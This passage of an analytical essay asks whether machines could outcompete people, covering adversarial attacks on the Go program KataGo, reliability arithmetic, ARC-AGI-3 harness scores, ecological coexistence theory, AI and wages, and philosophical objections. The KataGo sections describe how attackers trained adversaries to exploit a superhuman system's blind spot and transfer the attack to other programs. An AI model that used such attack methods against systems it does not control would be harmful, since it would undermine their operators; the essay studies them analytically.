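| Winner of nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer program | 78% |

The figure for December 2023 comes from *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's collection of games. The same attacker won 65% of the time when KataGo had 4,096 visits. A different attacker played the later version, so the rise to 56% doesn't show that further training made KataGo worse.

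All four attackers in the table used some form of the ring trick. The variants look nearly the same to a person and are equally easy to stop, but a program that had learned to stop one often could not stop the next. The transformer result is also evidence against the explanation proposed by KataGo's developer, that the program judged the safety of groups by a local method that failed on large rings. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only opponents that reason as it does may never encounter a position that would expose a shared error. If they are right, two programs with different structures had the same weakness because they had learned in the same way.

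KataGo remains far stronger than people in ordinary games. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1, but he had a two-stone handicap and had studied the program for months (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Before the match he said it was "currently impossible" to beat AI in an even game, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. In the game he lost, his estimated chance of winning at one point passed 99%. Shin needed two stones to win a close match, while Pelrine could give KataGo nine stones and still win with the ring trick. They faced different versions of KataGo under different conditions, but the contrast still shows how much a known weakness can help a weaker player.

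Shin also noticed a more ordinary weakness. When KataGo is behind, it doesn't take the desperate risks a human player might. This hardly matters in an even game, where KataGo is rarely behind, but in a handicap game it starts behind.

### One success or no failures

Suppose a program designs molecules, and each design has a 5% chance of working. If it makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is

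1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

Now suppose another program controls a chemical process with 100 steps. It gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single error ruins the batch. The chance that the whole process succeeds is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The two programs' results are the opposite of what one would expect from their success rates per attempt. The program that fails 19 times out of 20 is almost certain to deliver a working molecule, while the one that rarely makes a mistake spoils most of its batches.

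The first result depends on being able to tell which design works. A laboratory that can test molecules cheaply can afford 99 failures. Without a way to tell good designs from bad ones, the program's owner has to guess which of the 100 to use, with a 5% chance of being right. The failures also have to be harmless, which they would not be if each design were tested on a patient.

Independence matters just as much, and exact copies tend to fail on the same problems. A 5% success rate could mean that every attempt at every problem has a 5% chance of succeeding, or that the program always solves five problems in 100 and never solves the others. In the second case, running 100 copies on a randomly chosen problem still gives only a 5% chance of solving it. Real systems probably fall between these extremes. Having the copies try different approaches can help, but a thousand copies of KataGo would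 all misjudge the same ring of stones.

The second result changes greatly if the program can recover from errors. If it notices and corrects half of its mistakes, each step succeeds 99.5% of the time and the whole process succeeds 61% of the time. If it can instead discard a ruined batch and start again, ten attempts give a 99% chance of at least one good batch, but starting again is impossible when a failure kills a patient in surgery.

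METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes figures that show how much shorter tasks must be for a model to complete them more reliably. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the estimated length of task it completes half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the length it completes four times in five. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early that year, at about an hour and its 80% horizon at about a quarter of an hour. Newer models can complete much longer tasks, but the two horizons still measure performance at different levels of reliability.

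A simple model of failure gives a similar gap. If a system has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, and succeeds half the time on hour-long tasks, it will succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes. For 99% reliability, the tasks would have to last less than a minute. An employer who can check the system's results and discard the bad ones might therefore get useful work from it on hour-long tasks, while one who can't tolerate failure would get very little.

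Attacking is easier than defending, because an attacker needs only one trick that works and a defender has to block them all. People were the attackers against KataGo, but they would be the defenders if a machine were searching for a way into a hospital's computers.

### When a weakness saves the human side

A machine's weakness helps its human rivals only if they can find it and use it in the actual contest before anyone repairs it. The Go experiments show how hard this can be.

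KataGo came out in 2019 and many professionals and enthusiasts used it for practice and analysis, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring weakness before their adversary found it. Pelrine won without a computer's help during play, but he learned the trick from a program that had trained against a fixed copy of KataGo. A rival that nobody could copy, or that kept changing, would be much harder to study. Secrecy would not protect it completely, though. The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People using the ring trick have had more success against such programs than the adversary did. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that someone could develop an attack on a public system and use it on a private one.

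Even a known weakness may be hard to exploit. The passing trick worked almost every time against KataGo without search, but when KataGo used just eight visits per move, it lost only 15% of games to the adversary's standard version. A much slower version, which simulated KataGo's search in full, still won 88%. The standard version would therefore have been unreliable in a serious match, where KataGo would use far more visits. Other weaknesses are irrelevant to the contest, as deafness is to designing medicines.

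Tseng and colleagues found that a program can learn to resist a known attack with little computing. In their nine-round experiment, training the attacker took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. KataGo's developer could stop each attack soon after it appeared. The attackers kept winning because no repair covered the next variant, and because training a new attacker still took only a fraction of the computing used to train the program it beat. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still cited these exploits among the imperfections of programs trained by self-play.

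A company trying to hold off a machine competitor with tricks like these would need a steady supply of them, and it would need the competitor to keep competing after losing. The Go program KataGo can't refuse to play someone who keeps beating it the same way, but a trading firm whose program loses money to a strange pattern of orders can switch the program off within minutes.

### How quickly a gap can close

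The Go weakness has persisted despite years of attempted repairs, but other gaps between people and machines have lasted only months, including one that researchers had designed a test to measure.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that people could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with human players, so trying everything at random earns very little. However, OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

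By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows the model each game, passes on its moves and manages what it can remember.

OpenAI had discussed the harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After every move, the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves with brief notes. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest parts too. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with its reasoning kept and its older material summarised instead of deleted, and the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher figure, but the explanation is plausible, since a person who forgot their plan after every move would also play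 badly.

The test's organisers now report results from two harnesses, described in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the memory features that a model's developer built for it, so Astra could keep its hidden reasoning and have long records condensed. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% in this harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* observes is 34 points above its best Standard result. The same article warns against comparing the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%.

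Which harness matters depends on what we want to know. The Standard harness is better for comparing models, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should succeed under its conditions. But a company competing for business would run its model with every memory feature switched on, so the model's weaker performance without them would not help its human competitors. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar claim for another model, Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16%. The 99.95% figure is a software maker's claim for its own product, so it deserves less weight than the organisers' results.

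Astra, using the Provider Adapter, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to keep learning games in fewer actions than machines, even if machines learned to finish them. People probably still use far less energy. ARC Prize estimates that a brain uses less than a tenth of a cent of electricity to attempt one game, while each of Astra's runs through the test cost at least $17,000.

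Part of the improvement may have come from practice on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* reports signs of this with the two earlier tests in the series. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used the correct numbers for the colours in ARC puzzles without being told the code. A developer could also generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train a model on the successful ones. The paper argues that AI reasoning works best in fields where a model already has the relevant knowledge and something can check its answers exactly. In those fields, many unreliable attempts also add up to a reliable result. ARC-AGI-3 was meant to be harder to prepare for, since each game has new rules, but its games still have fixed mechanics and definite endings. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, and says the test lacks the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

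The low scores of March 2026 were therefore poor grounds for expecting people to stay ahead. Developers could measure the gap and work on it, and much of it disappeared once the models could remember what they had been doing. The ring weakness was harder to notice because KataGo's results against ordinary opponents were excellent. Astra could have a similar blind spot that its ARC-AGI-3 score wouldn't reveal, because the games were not designed to exploit a particular player's weaknesses.

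## Competition for resources and the limits of trade

To outcompete people rather than just outperform them, a machine has to want some of the same scarce things, such as land, electricity or paying customers. It doesn't have to think as we do or want those things for the same reasons. A farmer and a data centre owner can compete for water from the same river, one to grow maize and the other to cool computers.

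For about a century, ecologists have studied a version of this problem that does not consider intelligence. They ask how much two species can depend on the same resources before one drives out the other.

### Niche overlap

The biologist Georgy Gause popularised the idea that two species can live together only if their needs differ, as Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence*, recount. The ecologist Peter Chesson later developed a theory that also takes account of how unequal the competitors are. *A native annual forb locally excludes a closely related introduced species*, an experiment on two small flowering plants, gives his condition for two species to coexist:

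ρ < κ < 1/ρ

- ρ is the *niche overlap*, which compares how much the two species hold each other back with how much each holds itself back. It is 0 if they don't affect each other, and 1 if, on average, a rival does as much harm as another member of one's own species.
- κ is the *fitness ratio*, the competitive ability of one species divided by that of the other. It is 1 if they are evenly matched.

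The condition comes from imagining a few members of one species arriving where the other is already established. If each species can increase from such a small start, neither can eliminate the other. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* sets out the calculation, which a simple example can illustrate. Let S and W be the numbers of a stronger and a weaker plant, in hundreds, and let their growth rates be

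- stronger plant: 1.5 − S − ρW
- weaker plant: 1 − W − ρS

Alone, the stronger plant's population stops growing at 150 and the weaker one's at 100, so the fitness ratio is 1.5. If a few weaker plants arrive among 150 stronger ones, their numbers grow at a rate of 1 − 1.5ρ, where ρ is the overlap. The rate is 0.25 at an overlap of 0.5, so they increase, but −0.35 at an overlap of 0.9, so they die out. The stronger plant can spread among the weaker ones in both cases.

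| Niche overlap | Fitness ratios that allow coexistence | Result at a ratio of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 2 | 133 strong plants and 33 weak ones |
| 0.9 | 0.9 to 1.11 | 150 strong plants and no weak ones |

The stronger plant has the same advantage in both rows. The weaker one survives in the first row because it depends less on what its rival uses, but it has only a third as many plants as it would have alone. The stronger species has therefore outcompeted it without eliminating it.

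Two nearly identical species usually can't share a place easily, even though neither has much of an advantage. *Chesson's coexistence theory* (Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump, 2018) explains why. When two species differ slightly in one trait, halving the difference halves the gap in competitive ability but cuts the effect that protects the weaker species to a quarter. Below some difference, the protection is too small to make up for even a tiny disadvantage. In the plants' case, similarity in what they use makes it more likely that one will replace the other.

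### Relatives and strangers

Chesson's condition does not depend on how the species are built or where they came from. In 1859, Charles Darwin suggested that ancestry might affect a newcomer's chances in two opposite ways. A species with close relatives among the natives is probably suited to the local conditions, as they are. But it probably also needs the same things and suffers from the same pests. Ecologists call this Darwin's naturalisation conundrum.

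Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Exotic fishes that are phylogenetically close but functionally distant to native fishes*, tested both ideas on 965 deliberate introductions of fish into 673 Swedish lakes. The records go back to 1685 and include failed introductions, which most studies of invaders leave out. They estimated relatedness from three genes, and functional similarity from ten body measurements that affect how a fish feeds and swims, such as eye size and mouth position. Fish were more likely to establish themselves if they were closely related to the natives and less likely if they were functionally similar to them, so close relatives that functioned differently had the best chance.

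*Evidence for environmental filtering and limiting similarity depends on spatial scale*, a long-term grassland survey, found a similar split. Introduced plants covered more ground where they were closely related to the plants already there. But within plots of half a square metre, where neighbours compete directly for light and soil, introduced plants did better if their traits differed from their neighbours'.

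How closely successful newcomers are related to the natives also depends on climate. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *A latitudinal gradient in Darwin’s naturalization conundrum at the global scale*, compared 9,531 plant species that had spread beyond their native range with the native plants of 487 regions. The newcomers tended to be more closely related to the natives near the poles than near the equator. This fits the idea that the main difficulty for a plant is the weather in a harsh climate and competition in a mild one. Australasia showed the reverse pattern, probably because dryness is the main obstacle there.

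Ancestry doesn't always help predict the outcome of an invasion. *A phylogenetic analysis of the British flora* found no evidence that having close native relatives affected how invasive a plant was. *Darwin's naturalization hypothesis does not explain the spread of nonnative weed species* cites a review of many studies in which close native relatives made invasion less likely in plots ten metres across, but not over areas as large as California.

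Li, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Niche and fitness differences determine invasion success and impact*, measured competition directly instead of inferring it from physical traits or ancestry. They grew eight kinds of pond bacteria in test tubes, alone and in pairs, and then added one of three outsiders. They measured how much each outsider and each native slowed the other's growth. Relatedness predicted these effects poorly. Differences in niche best explained how well an outsider did, while its competitive advantage best explained how much it changed the native populations.

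Shared ancestry is a rough counterpart to similarity of structure, and the fish results show that it can have the opposite effect from similarity in how a species makes its living. A machine shares no ancestry with us but still competes with an accountant if it sells tax returns. It also lacks whatever advantages species related to the natives inherit, but engineers can supply some of those by building it to use our power sockets, roads and languages.

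### What doesn't carry over

Chesson's condition applies to two species, and it can fail when there are more. Barabás and colleagues describe three species spaced evenly along a single trait. The middle one can beat either neighbour alone, but it can't enter a place where both are established. They stress that an organism's competitive advantage changes with the soil, the predators and the other competitors. Clark and colleagues warn that in communities with many species, each species may be able to increase from small numbers even if they don't all survive together. An economy has far more parties than any of these examples.

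People and companies can also change what they use much faster than a fish can. An accountant who loses tax work may start advising on mergers, which reduces her overlap with the program that replaced her.

The largest difference is that plants, unlike people, can't own things or make agreements. A weaker plant gets only the light and water it can reach, but a weaker person may own a field that a stronger party wants and can charge rent for it, if the stronger party would rather pay than take it.

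### Comparative advantage

Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* discusses the common comparison that AGI is to us as we are to ants. Some people argue that even then the machines would find it worth trading with us, because their time has an opportunity cost. An hour that a machine spends on one job can't be spent on another.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 units of good A or 10 units of good B, and a person can make 10 of A or 5 of B. The AI is better at both. But to make one unit of B, the AI must give up 10 units of A, while the person gives up only 2. The person therefore has a *comparative advantage* in B, a principle that David Ricardo applied to trade between countries in 1817.

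If both have been making some of each good, they can gain by specialising. The AI moves one hour from B to A, which adds 100 A and loses 10 B. People move two hours from A to B, which adds 10 B and loses 20 A. Total output of A rises by 80, and output of B is unchanged. Any price between 2 and 10 units of A for one unit of B leaves both sides better off than without trade. At a price of 6, an hour spent making B earns a person 30 A, three times what she could make in that hour.

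The economics writer Noah Smith applied this argument to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He argued that computing power will always be limited, so its owners will use it where they gain the most from it and leave other work to people, perhaps at high wages.

The example leaves out the cost of dealing with people. Suppose explaining a job to a person and checking the result takes the AI half an hour for every hour the person works. In that half hour, the AI could have made 5 B, as much as the person produces in the full hour. It would have no reason to hire her at any wage. This may be why nobody trades with ants, some of which could do useful work if we could tell them what we wanted.

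### When machine hours can be added

So far, the number of AI hours has been fixed. Suppose instead that anyone can get another AI hour for c. That hour makes 10 B, so B can't sell for more than c/10 for long, because at a higher price somebody would add more AI hours and undercut it. A person makes 5 B in an hour and therefore earns at most c/2.

| Cost of an AI hour | Most a human hour can earn | Most an eight-hour day can earn |
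|---|---|---|
| $40 | $20 | $160 |
| $3 | $1.50 | $12 |
| $0.10 | $0.05 | $0.40 |

If food and shelter cost $12 a day, a person with no other income can't live on her wages once an AI hour costs less than $3. Her comparative advantage is the same in every row, and she still earns the most by making B, because making A would pay her only c/10 an hour. But the job in which she has a comparative advantage may still pay too little to live on.

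However, a falling wage does not necessarily make people poorer, because goods become cheaper too. Competition brings the price of A down to c/100, so an hour's pay buys 50 A whatever c is, five times as much as the person could make on her own. If people needed only A and B, cheap AI would make them better off.

The danger comes from necessities that don't get cheaper. Suppose a plot of land can either grow one person's food or hold solar panels that power 50,000 AI hours a year. If an AI hour costs $1, and 20 cents of that goes to renting land for the panels, the plot will rent for $10,000 a year. If an AI hour replaces an hour of human work, someone who works 2,000 hours a year earns at most $2,000, so she can't afford the land that would feed her. People and AIs would be competing for the same land, as species with overlapping niches compete for the same resources. In *AGI could drive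 wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett makes the related argument that if the number of AI workers grows much faster than the supply of land and equipment, each additional worker adds less output, and wages could fall below the cost of staying alive.

Something like this happened to horses. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules early in the twentieth century and about three million by 1960. Horses could still pull a plough just as well, and tractors did not resemble them or need hay. But on most farms a horse's work was no longer worth the cost of keeping it, and farmers could put the land that had grown its feed to other uses.

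### An economy that can automate everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out a general version of the wage cap. He assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power will grow without limit. He defines AGI by the work it can do, regardless of how it works inside. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise him for defining it in economic terms.

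In his model, one unit of a person's work is worth at most

W = A × α

where α is the computing power needed to do the same work and A is the value of what one more unit of computing power would produce. The example above has the same form, since a human hour of making B saves half an AI hour. People can go on earning this wage after machines have learned to do their jobs, because using a computer for one job still means not using it for another.

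Restrepo also explains why Ricardo's principle doesn't reserve any essential job for people. If machines made only good A and a fixed number of people made all of good B, the economy would have more and more A for each unit of B. When both goods are essential, moving some machines to B becomes worthwhile. Ricardo's principle requires only one of two trading countries to specialise. A large enough country makes both goods and sets their relative price, as the machines do in Restrepo's model.

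He distinguishes *bottleneck* work from *supplementary* work. Without bottleneck work, growth would stall or the price of that work would rise without limit, while supplementary work can stay at a fixed level as the economy grows. Bottlenecks may include producing energy and growing food, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary. Machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. They may never take over some supplementary work, but its wages are also capped, because owners would automate it if people cost more than machines.

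Labour's share of income then shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹. On those figures, today's computers together match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. With eight billion people, labour's share would have to fall below 1% once computers reached somewhere between 10²⁸ and 10³⁰ operations a second, ten million to a billion times the present total.

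But the comparison with brains assumes that a computer needs as much processing as a brain to do a person's job. A pocket calculator does arithmetic with far less. If a machine can do a job in an unfamiliar way with a thousandth of the brain's computation, the most a person can earn from that job also falls by a factor of a thousand, for any given value of A. The cap depends on the cheapest method that works, whether or not it resembles ours, so a machine that thinks differently could be a more damaging competitor than a simulated human.

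Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages would be at least as high as they were before AGI. If a representative group of workers withdrew to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they would make as much as before. An efficient market would already have moved them there if they could make more in the zone than they were adding to the AI economy, so they must be adding at least that much. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument works only if human skill and computing power are the only scarce resources. Otherwise, workers in the zone would have to bid against everyone else for land and energy. He thinks AI would also help to expand those supplies, and that even if it didn't, the total income from labour and land together would still rise. But wages could fall even as that total rose, leaving workers who own no land worse off.

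### Work that only people can do

Fortune (2026) presented the same model as a reason to expect that most human work will survive, because most of it "simply isn't important enough to bother replacing". Restrepo was more cautious. He called it an intriguing possibility that much of today's work may never be automated, and said such work might offer continuity but not rising wages. In his model, a job is not automated when so many people are available to do it that their wages are too low to make automation worthwhile.

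A better argument for lasting human work is that customers sometimes want a person. Restrepo doubts that this preference would survive a good enough alternative. He imagines a machine that performs as well as the best therapists, is available at any time and has perfect information about the patient, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. He assumes that more computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch, so α is large but still finite.

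This is plausible for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but less so where the person is part of what the customer is buying. People watch human sprinters although motorcycles are faster. No amount of computing power can supply a human sprinter, so for such services α is infinite and Restrepo's cap doesn't apply. If people always spent a tenth of their income on these services, a tenth of all income would go to human workers however rich the economy became, and their wages would rise with it. But if customers spent a fixed sum, labour's share would still shrink towards zero as the economy grew. How much workers earn therefore depends largely on how the owners of machines choose to spend their money, and on whether their tastes last.

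In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh use a single model to show how automation could lead to either rising or collapsing wages. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines become able to do increasingly complex ones. If there is no limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do, and enough very complex tasks exist, people always have work and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit, wages collapse once machines reach it. Wages can also fall before then if automation moves faster than investment in the capital that people work with.

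The speed of automation matters to individual workers even if total wages don't fall. In Restrepo's model, a shortage of computing power makes automation gradual, so workers have time to move to tasks that machines haven't taken over. If computing power is plentiful and automation is limited by knowledge of how to automate a job, a breakthrough can cut a worker's pay suddenly. Once machines can do the last task her skills suit, her wage always drops, because she loses the premium she earned for being hard to replace.

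Most income in this economy goes to whoever owns the computers. Restrepo suggests that governments could redistribute it as a universal income, or treat computing power as a public resource and share the returns. The horses had no claim on what the tractors produced, but people with enough property or a secure public income could lose all paid work to machines and still live well, and human values might still direct what the machines did.

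## Arguments that a superior mind must resemble ours

Restrepo's model assumes that computers will eventually do every kind of valuable work, by whatever method. Some thinkers would reject that assumption because they believe a mind must be deeply like ours to do everything ours does. The physicist David Deutsch holds that every mind capable of new ideas works as ours does, and that none can surpass ours in kind. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that a machine would need something like a human body to cope with everyday life. The philosopher John Searle argued that computers lack the consciousness that real intelligence and motives require.

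### Universal explainers

Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computation, claims that people can already create any explanation that any mind could create. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he concluded that there can be "no such thing as a superhuman mind as such". Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, gives a shorter version of the argument. It has six steps:

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
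2. A brain is a universal computer, so with enough time and memory it could run any program that any other computer can run.
3. So a person could think anything a machine could think, within the limits of speed and memory.
4. Every thinker creates new explanations in the same way, by guessing and then criticising the guesses, and people can already do this without limit.
5. So a superior mind could differ from ours only in speed and memory.
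6. Technology can give people as much speed and memory as any machine has.

In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch illustrates step 2 with washing machines. He explains that they once had custom electronics that could only run a washing machine, but manufacturers now find it cheaper to use a general-purpose chip with a washing program. Deutsch thinks minds likewise run different programs on equally universal hardware.

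Step 4 is David Deutsch's answer to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who speculated that parts of reality may be as far beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, Deutsch says that if we lack only speed or memory, pencils and computers can make up for it. If no tool could help, he argues, then Rees is claiming that part of the world can't be explained at all, which Deutsch compares to believing in the supernatural.

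The argument is strongest as a claim about what is possible in principle. Deutsch himself told Patel, in *David Deutsch*, that we couldn't solve some travelling salesman problems in the age of the universe. Solving one means finding the shortest round trip through a list of towns. With 21 towns, there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ possible routes. A person who checked one route every second would need 39 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe. A machine that checked a trillion routes a second would finish in two weeks. The person and the machine could follow the same method, but only the machine would be fast enough to be useful to a delivery company.

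Being able to run a program is also different from having it. A new laptop could run the world's best chess program, but it can't play chess until someone installs a chess program. Deutsch made much the same point to Pinker, a psychologist, when he said that a universal machine doesn't come with the knowledge it needs. So even if people could eventually learn everything a machine knows, the machine might know it first.

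Häggström (2022) puts the objection more bluntly in *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, arguing that if being a universal explainer protected people from defeat by robots, it would also protect him from losing at chess to Magnus Carlsen. The reader he was answering objected that Deutsch had never claimed people can't be defeated. That is fair, since Deutsch's 2019 essay warns that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are". But then, even if Deutsch's argument is sound, it doesn't settle who would win.

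Another problem with step 3 is that someone can carry out a computation without understanding it. One participant in the discussion of universal explainers imagines teaching advanced physics to himself as a kindergarten pupil. The child could learn to manipulate the symbols, but he wouldn't know why he was doing it and couldn't work out the method again if he forgot it. An adult who followed an alien mind's reasoning line by line might be in the same position. Deutsch could reply that she only needs more memory and more time to study. That may be true, but she might not have enough time in a contest.

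Deutsch applies his argument only to AGIs, which he regards as people and as entirely different from today's AI. In TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), he said that AI "can't create something new", though it may arrive at new implications of what it already has. This is hard to test, because even a proof of a famous conjecture is an implication of known axioms. He has since accepted a possible test proposed by OpenAI's Sam Altman. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch would be convinced by a model that solved quantum gravity and explained why it had chosen that problem.

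A machine could win many contests without passing Altman's test. Deutsch observes that a chess program can't decide mid-game to play for the most interesting position instead of a win. He calls this a disability, but it doesn't make the program easier to beat.

### Would speed alone be enough?

Deutsch accepts that faster hardware would matter. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview, he says that a pure mathematician who could think ten times as fast would do ten times as much thinking. If she raced an ordinary mathematician to prove a theorem, and both had the same chance of finding the proof in any hour of thought, the slower one would find it first only about once in 11 races.

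He adds that an astronomer would still have to wait three years for data from a satellite. How much this wait protects the slower party depends on how the work is rewarded. If the project also takes a person one year of thought, a machine that thinks ten times as fast will finish in about 3.1 years instead of four. If customers pay for each completed project, the machine earns only about 30% more than the person. If the first to finish gets a patent and the second gets nothing, the machine's eleven-month lead is enough to win the whole reward.

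Deutsch's main reply is step 6, that people can use the same fast computers. Patel doubts that anyone can easily expand the speed and memory of a human brain. A fast computer speeds up only the work its user gives it, and she still has to read and judge the results at her own pace. Deutsch estimates that language models have made him perhaps twice as fast at writing. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he expected people would eventually have add-ons for the brain itself. These might restore equality, but only if people can afford them and get them before losing what they were competing for.

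Deutsch is also unimpressed by the idea of a billion copies of a brilliant mind. He says the copies would all want the same dream job, so a second copy would add almost nothing to the economic value of the first. This may be a good reason for an AGI not to copy itself, particularly if it has legal rights and must pay for its own computer, as he thinks it should. But it shouldn't reassure a person who already has that job, because she would be competing with the copies too.

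If Deutsch's argument is right, any creative machine is more likely to be structured like us, but a machine that differed from us only in speed could still outcompete us.

### Bodies and common sense

Dreyfus began criticising AI in the 1960s, when most researchers were writing out facts and rules for their programs by hand. Dreyfus (1998), in *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, blamed the failure of that approach on the problem of common-sense knowledge. In a 2007 essay, Dreyfus used the example of a bet on a horse race. A gambler normally considers the horse's age, its past results, the jockey and the competition. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner, and an experienced gambler would see at once that such a fact could matter. His argument runs as follows:

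1. In everyday life, almost any fact can turn out to matter to almost any task.
2. A program can't go through everything it knows to find what matters now, and nobody knows how to write rules that would do it.
3. People avoid this problem because their bodies, needs and past experience make the important things stand out. A teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corners of a classroom but opens a window when the room gets too warm.
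4. So a machine that learned to act intelligently in our world would need a model of "a body very much like ours", with our needs, pleasures, pains, ways of moving and culture.
5. Nobody will be able to build such a model.

Steps 1 and 2 were good objections to the programs of the time. Step 4 is the weak point, because step 3 describes how people notice what matters, and it doesn't follow that no other method would work. Language models learn from text, most of it written by people with bodies about what mattered to them. Vets, gamblers and stable owners have described what can go wrong with a horse. A model trained on their writing can treat an allergy as relevant to a race without having a body itself.

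Dreyfus also relied on a contrast between brains and computers that has since weakened. The neuroscientist Walter Freeman had found that when a rabbit learns a new smell, its brain's patterns for all the other smells shift slightly. Freeman contrasted this with a computer's memory, where each item has its own place and adding one doesn't change the others. In an artificial neural network, however, many memories share the same weights, so learning something new changes the old memories too, often more than engineers want.

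The computer scientist Yann LeCun makes a more recent case against language models. At Davos in January, he said they have succeeded because "language is easy" (Fortune, 2026). They can pass the bar exam and write code, he said, but they don't deal with the real world, which is why we have no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere. According to Brown University (2026), he sees large language models as essentially a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. He has a commercial interest in this view, since his company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to develop an alternative, though the companies he criticises have an even larger interest in the opposite view.

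LeCun draws a very different conclusion from Dreyfus, though he may sound like an ally. He wants machines to have a *world model*, an internal model that predicts what will happen next and what would happen if the machine acted. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* describes how he proposes to build one. His programs learn an abstract description of the scene in a video and predict how that will change. They don't try to predict every pixel of the next frame, which is hopeless because too many details are unpredictable, such as the exact movement of each leaf on a tree. They have already learned from video, without hands, hunger or a human upbringing, to flag physically impossible events.

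A machine could need a world model without needing a human one. LeCun complains that machines can't yet do what a cat can, and a cat's model of the world is not a human one. A machine that nursed patients or sold houses would also need to predict how people behave, but it could do so without being like them, just as a vet can understand cows well enough to treat them without wanting what cows want.

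Dreyfus thought that things could matter to a machine only if it had something like our needs and desires. A machine does need some way of ranking outcomes to choose between actions. But Pinker points out that even a thermostat has a goal, in the sense that it works to reduce the difference between the actual temperature and the one on the dial. A thermostat is too simple to cope with an open world, but it shows that a machine can pursue a result without feeling hot or cold.

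Both sides' predictions have a mixed record. *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* recounts that in 1965 he argued against a set of optimistic forecasts, including one that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. Dreyfus was right about the deadline, but in 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. In January 2026, Fortune's report from Davos contrasted AI that tackles unproved conjectures with AI that comes up with breakthrough conjectures of its own, which would be much harder.

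LeCun's own examples show that machines can do a great deal of work with text and code without the model of a human body that Dreyfus claimed they would need. Dreyfus's claim has not been refuted for physical work, where machines have made less progress. LeCun's claim that language models can't reach human-level intelligence is still disputed. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence against the idea that these models can't cope with unfamiliar situations, although a puzzle game with fixed rules is much simpler than working in a stranger's kitchen.

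Even if machines remained poor at physical work, they could outcompete people at work done on computers. A machine that couldn't lay bricks could also pay a bricklayer. This would add to its costs and leave people with manual skills some bargaining power, but it wouldn't help accountants.

### Understanding and consciousness

In 1980, Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to put together answers and passes them back. The answers are so good that the people outside believe they are talking to a fluent speaker, but Searle doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He argued that a computer does nothing more than he does, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

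A common reply is that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about this. The thought experiment also raises a problem for Deutsch, who infers that we could think anything an AGI could think because a brain could emulate the AGI's computations. Searle emulates a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't seem to have a Chinese speaker's thoughts.

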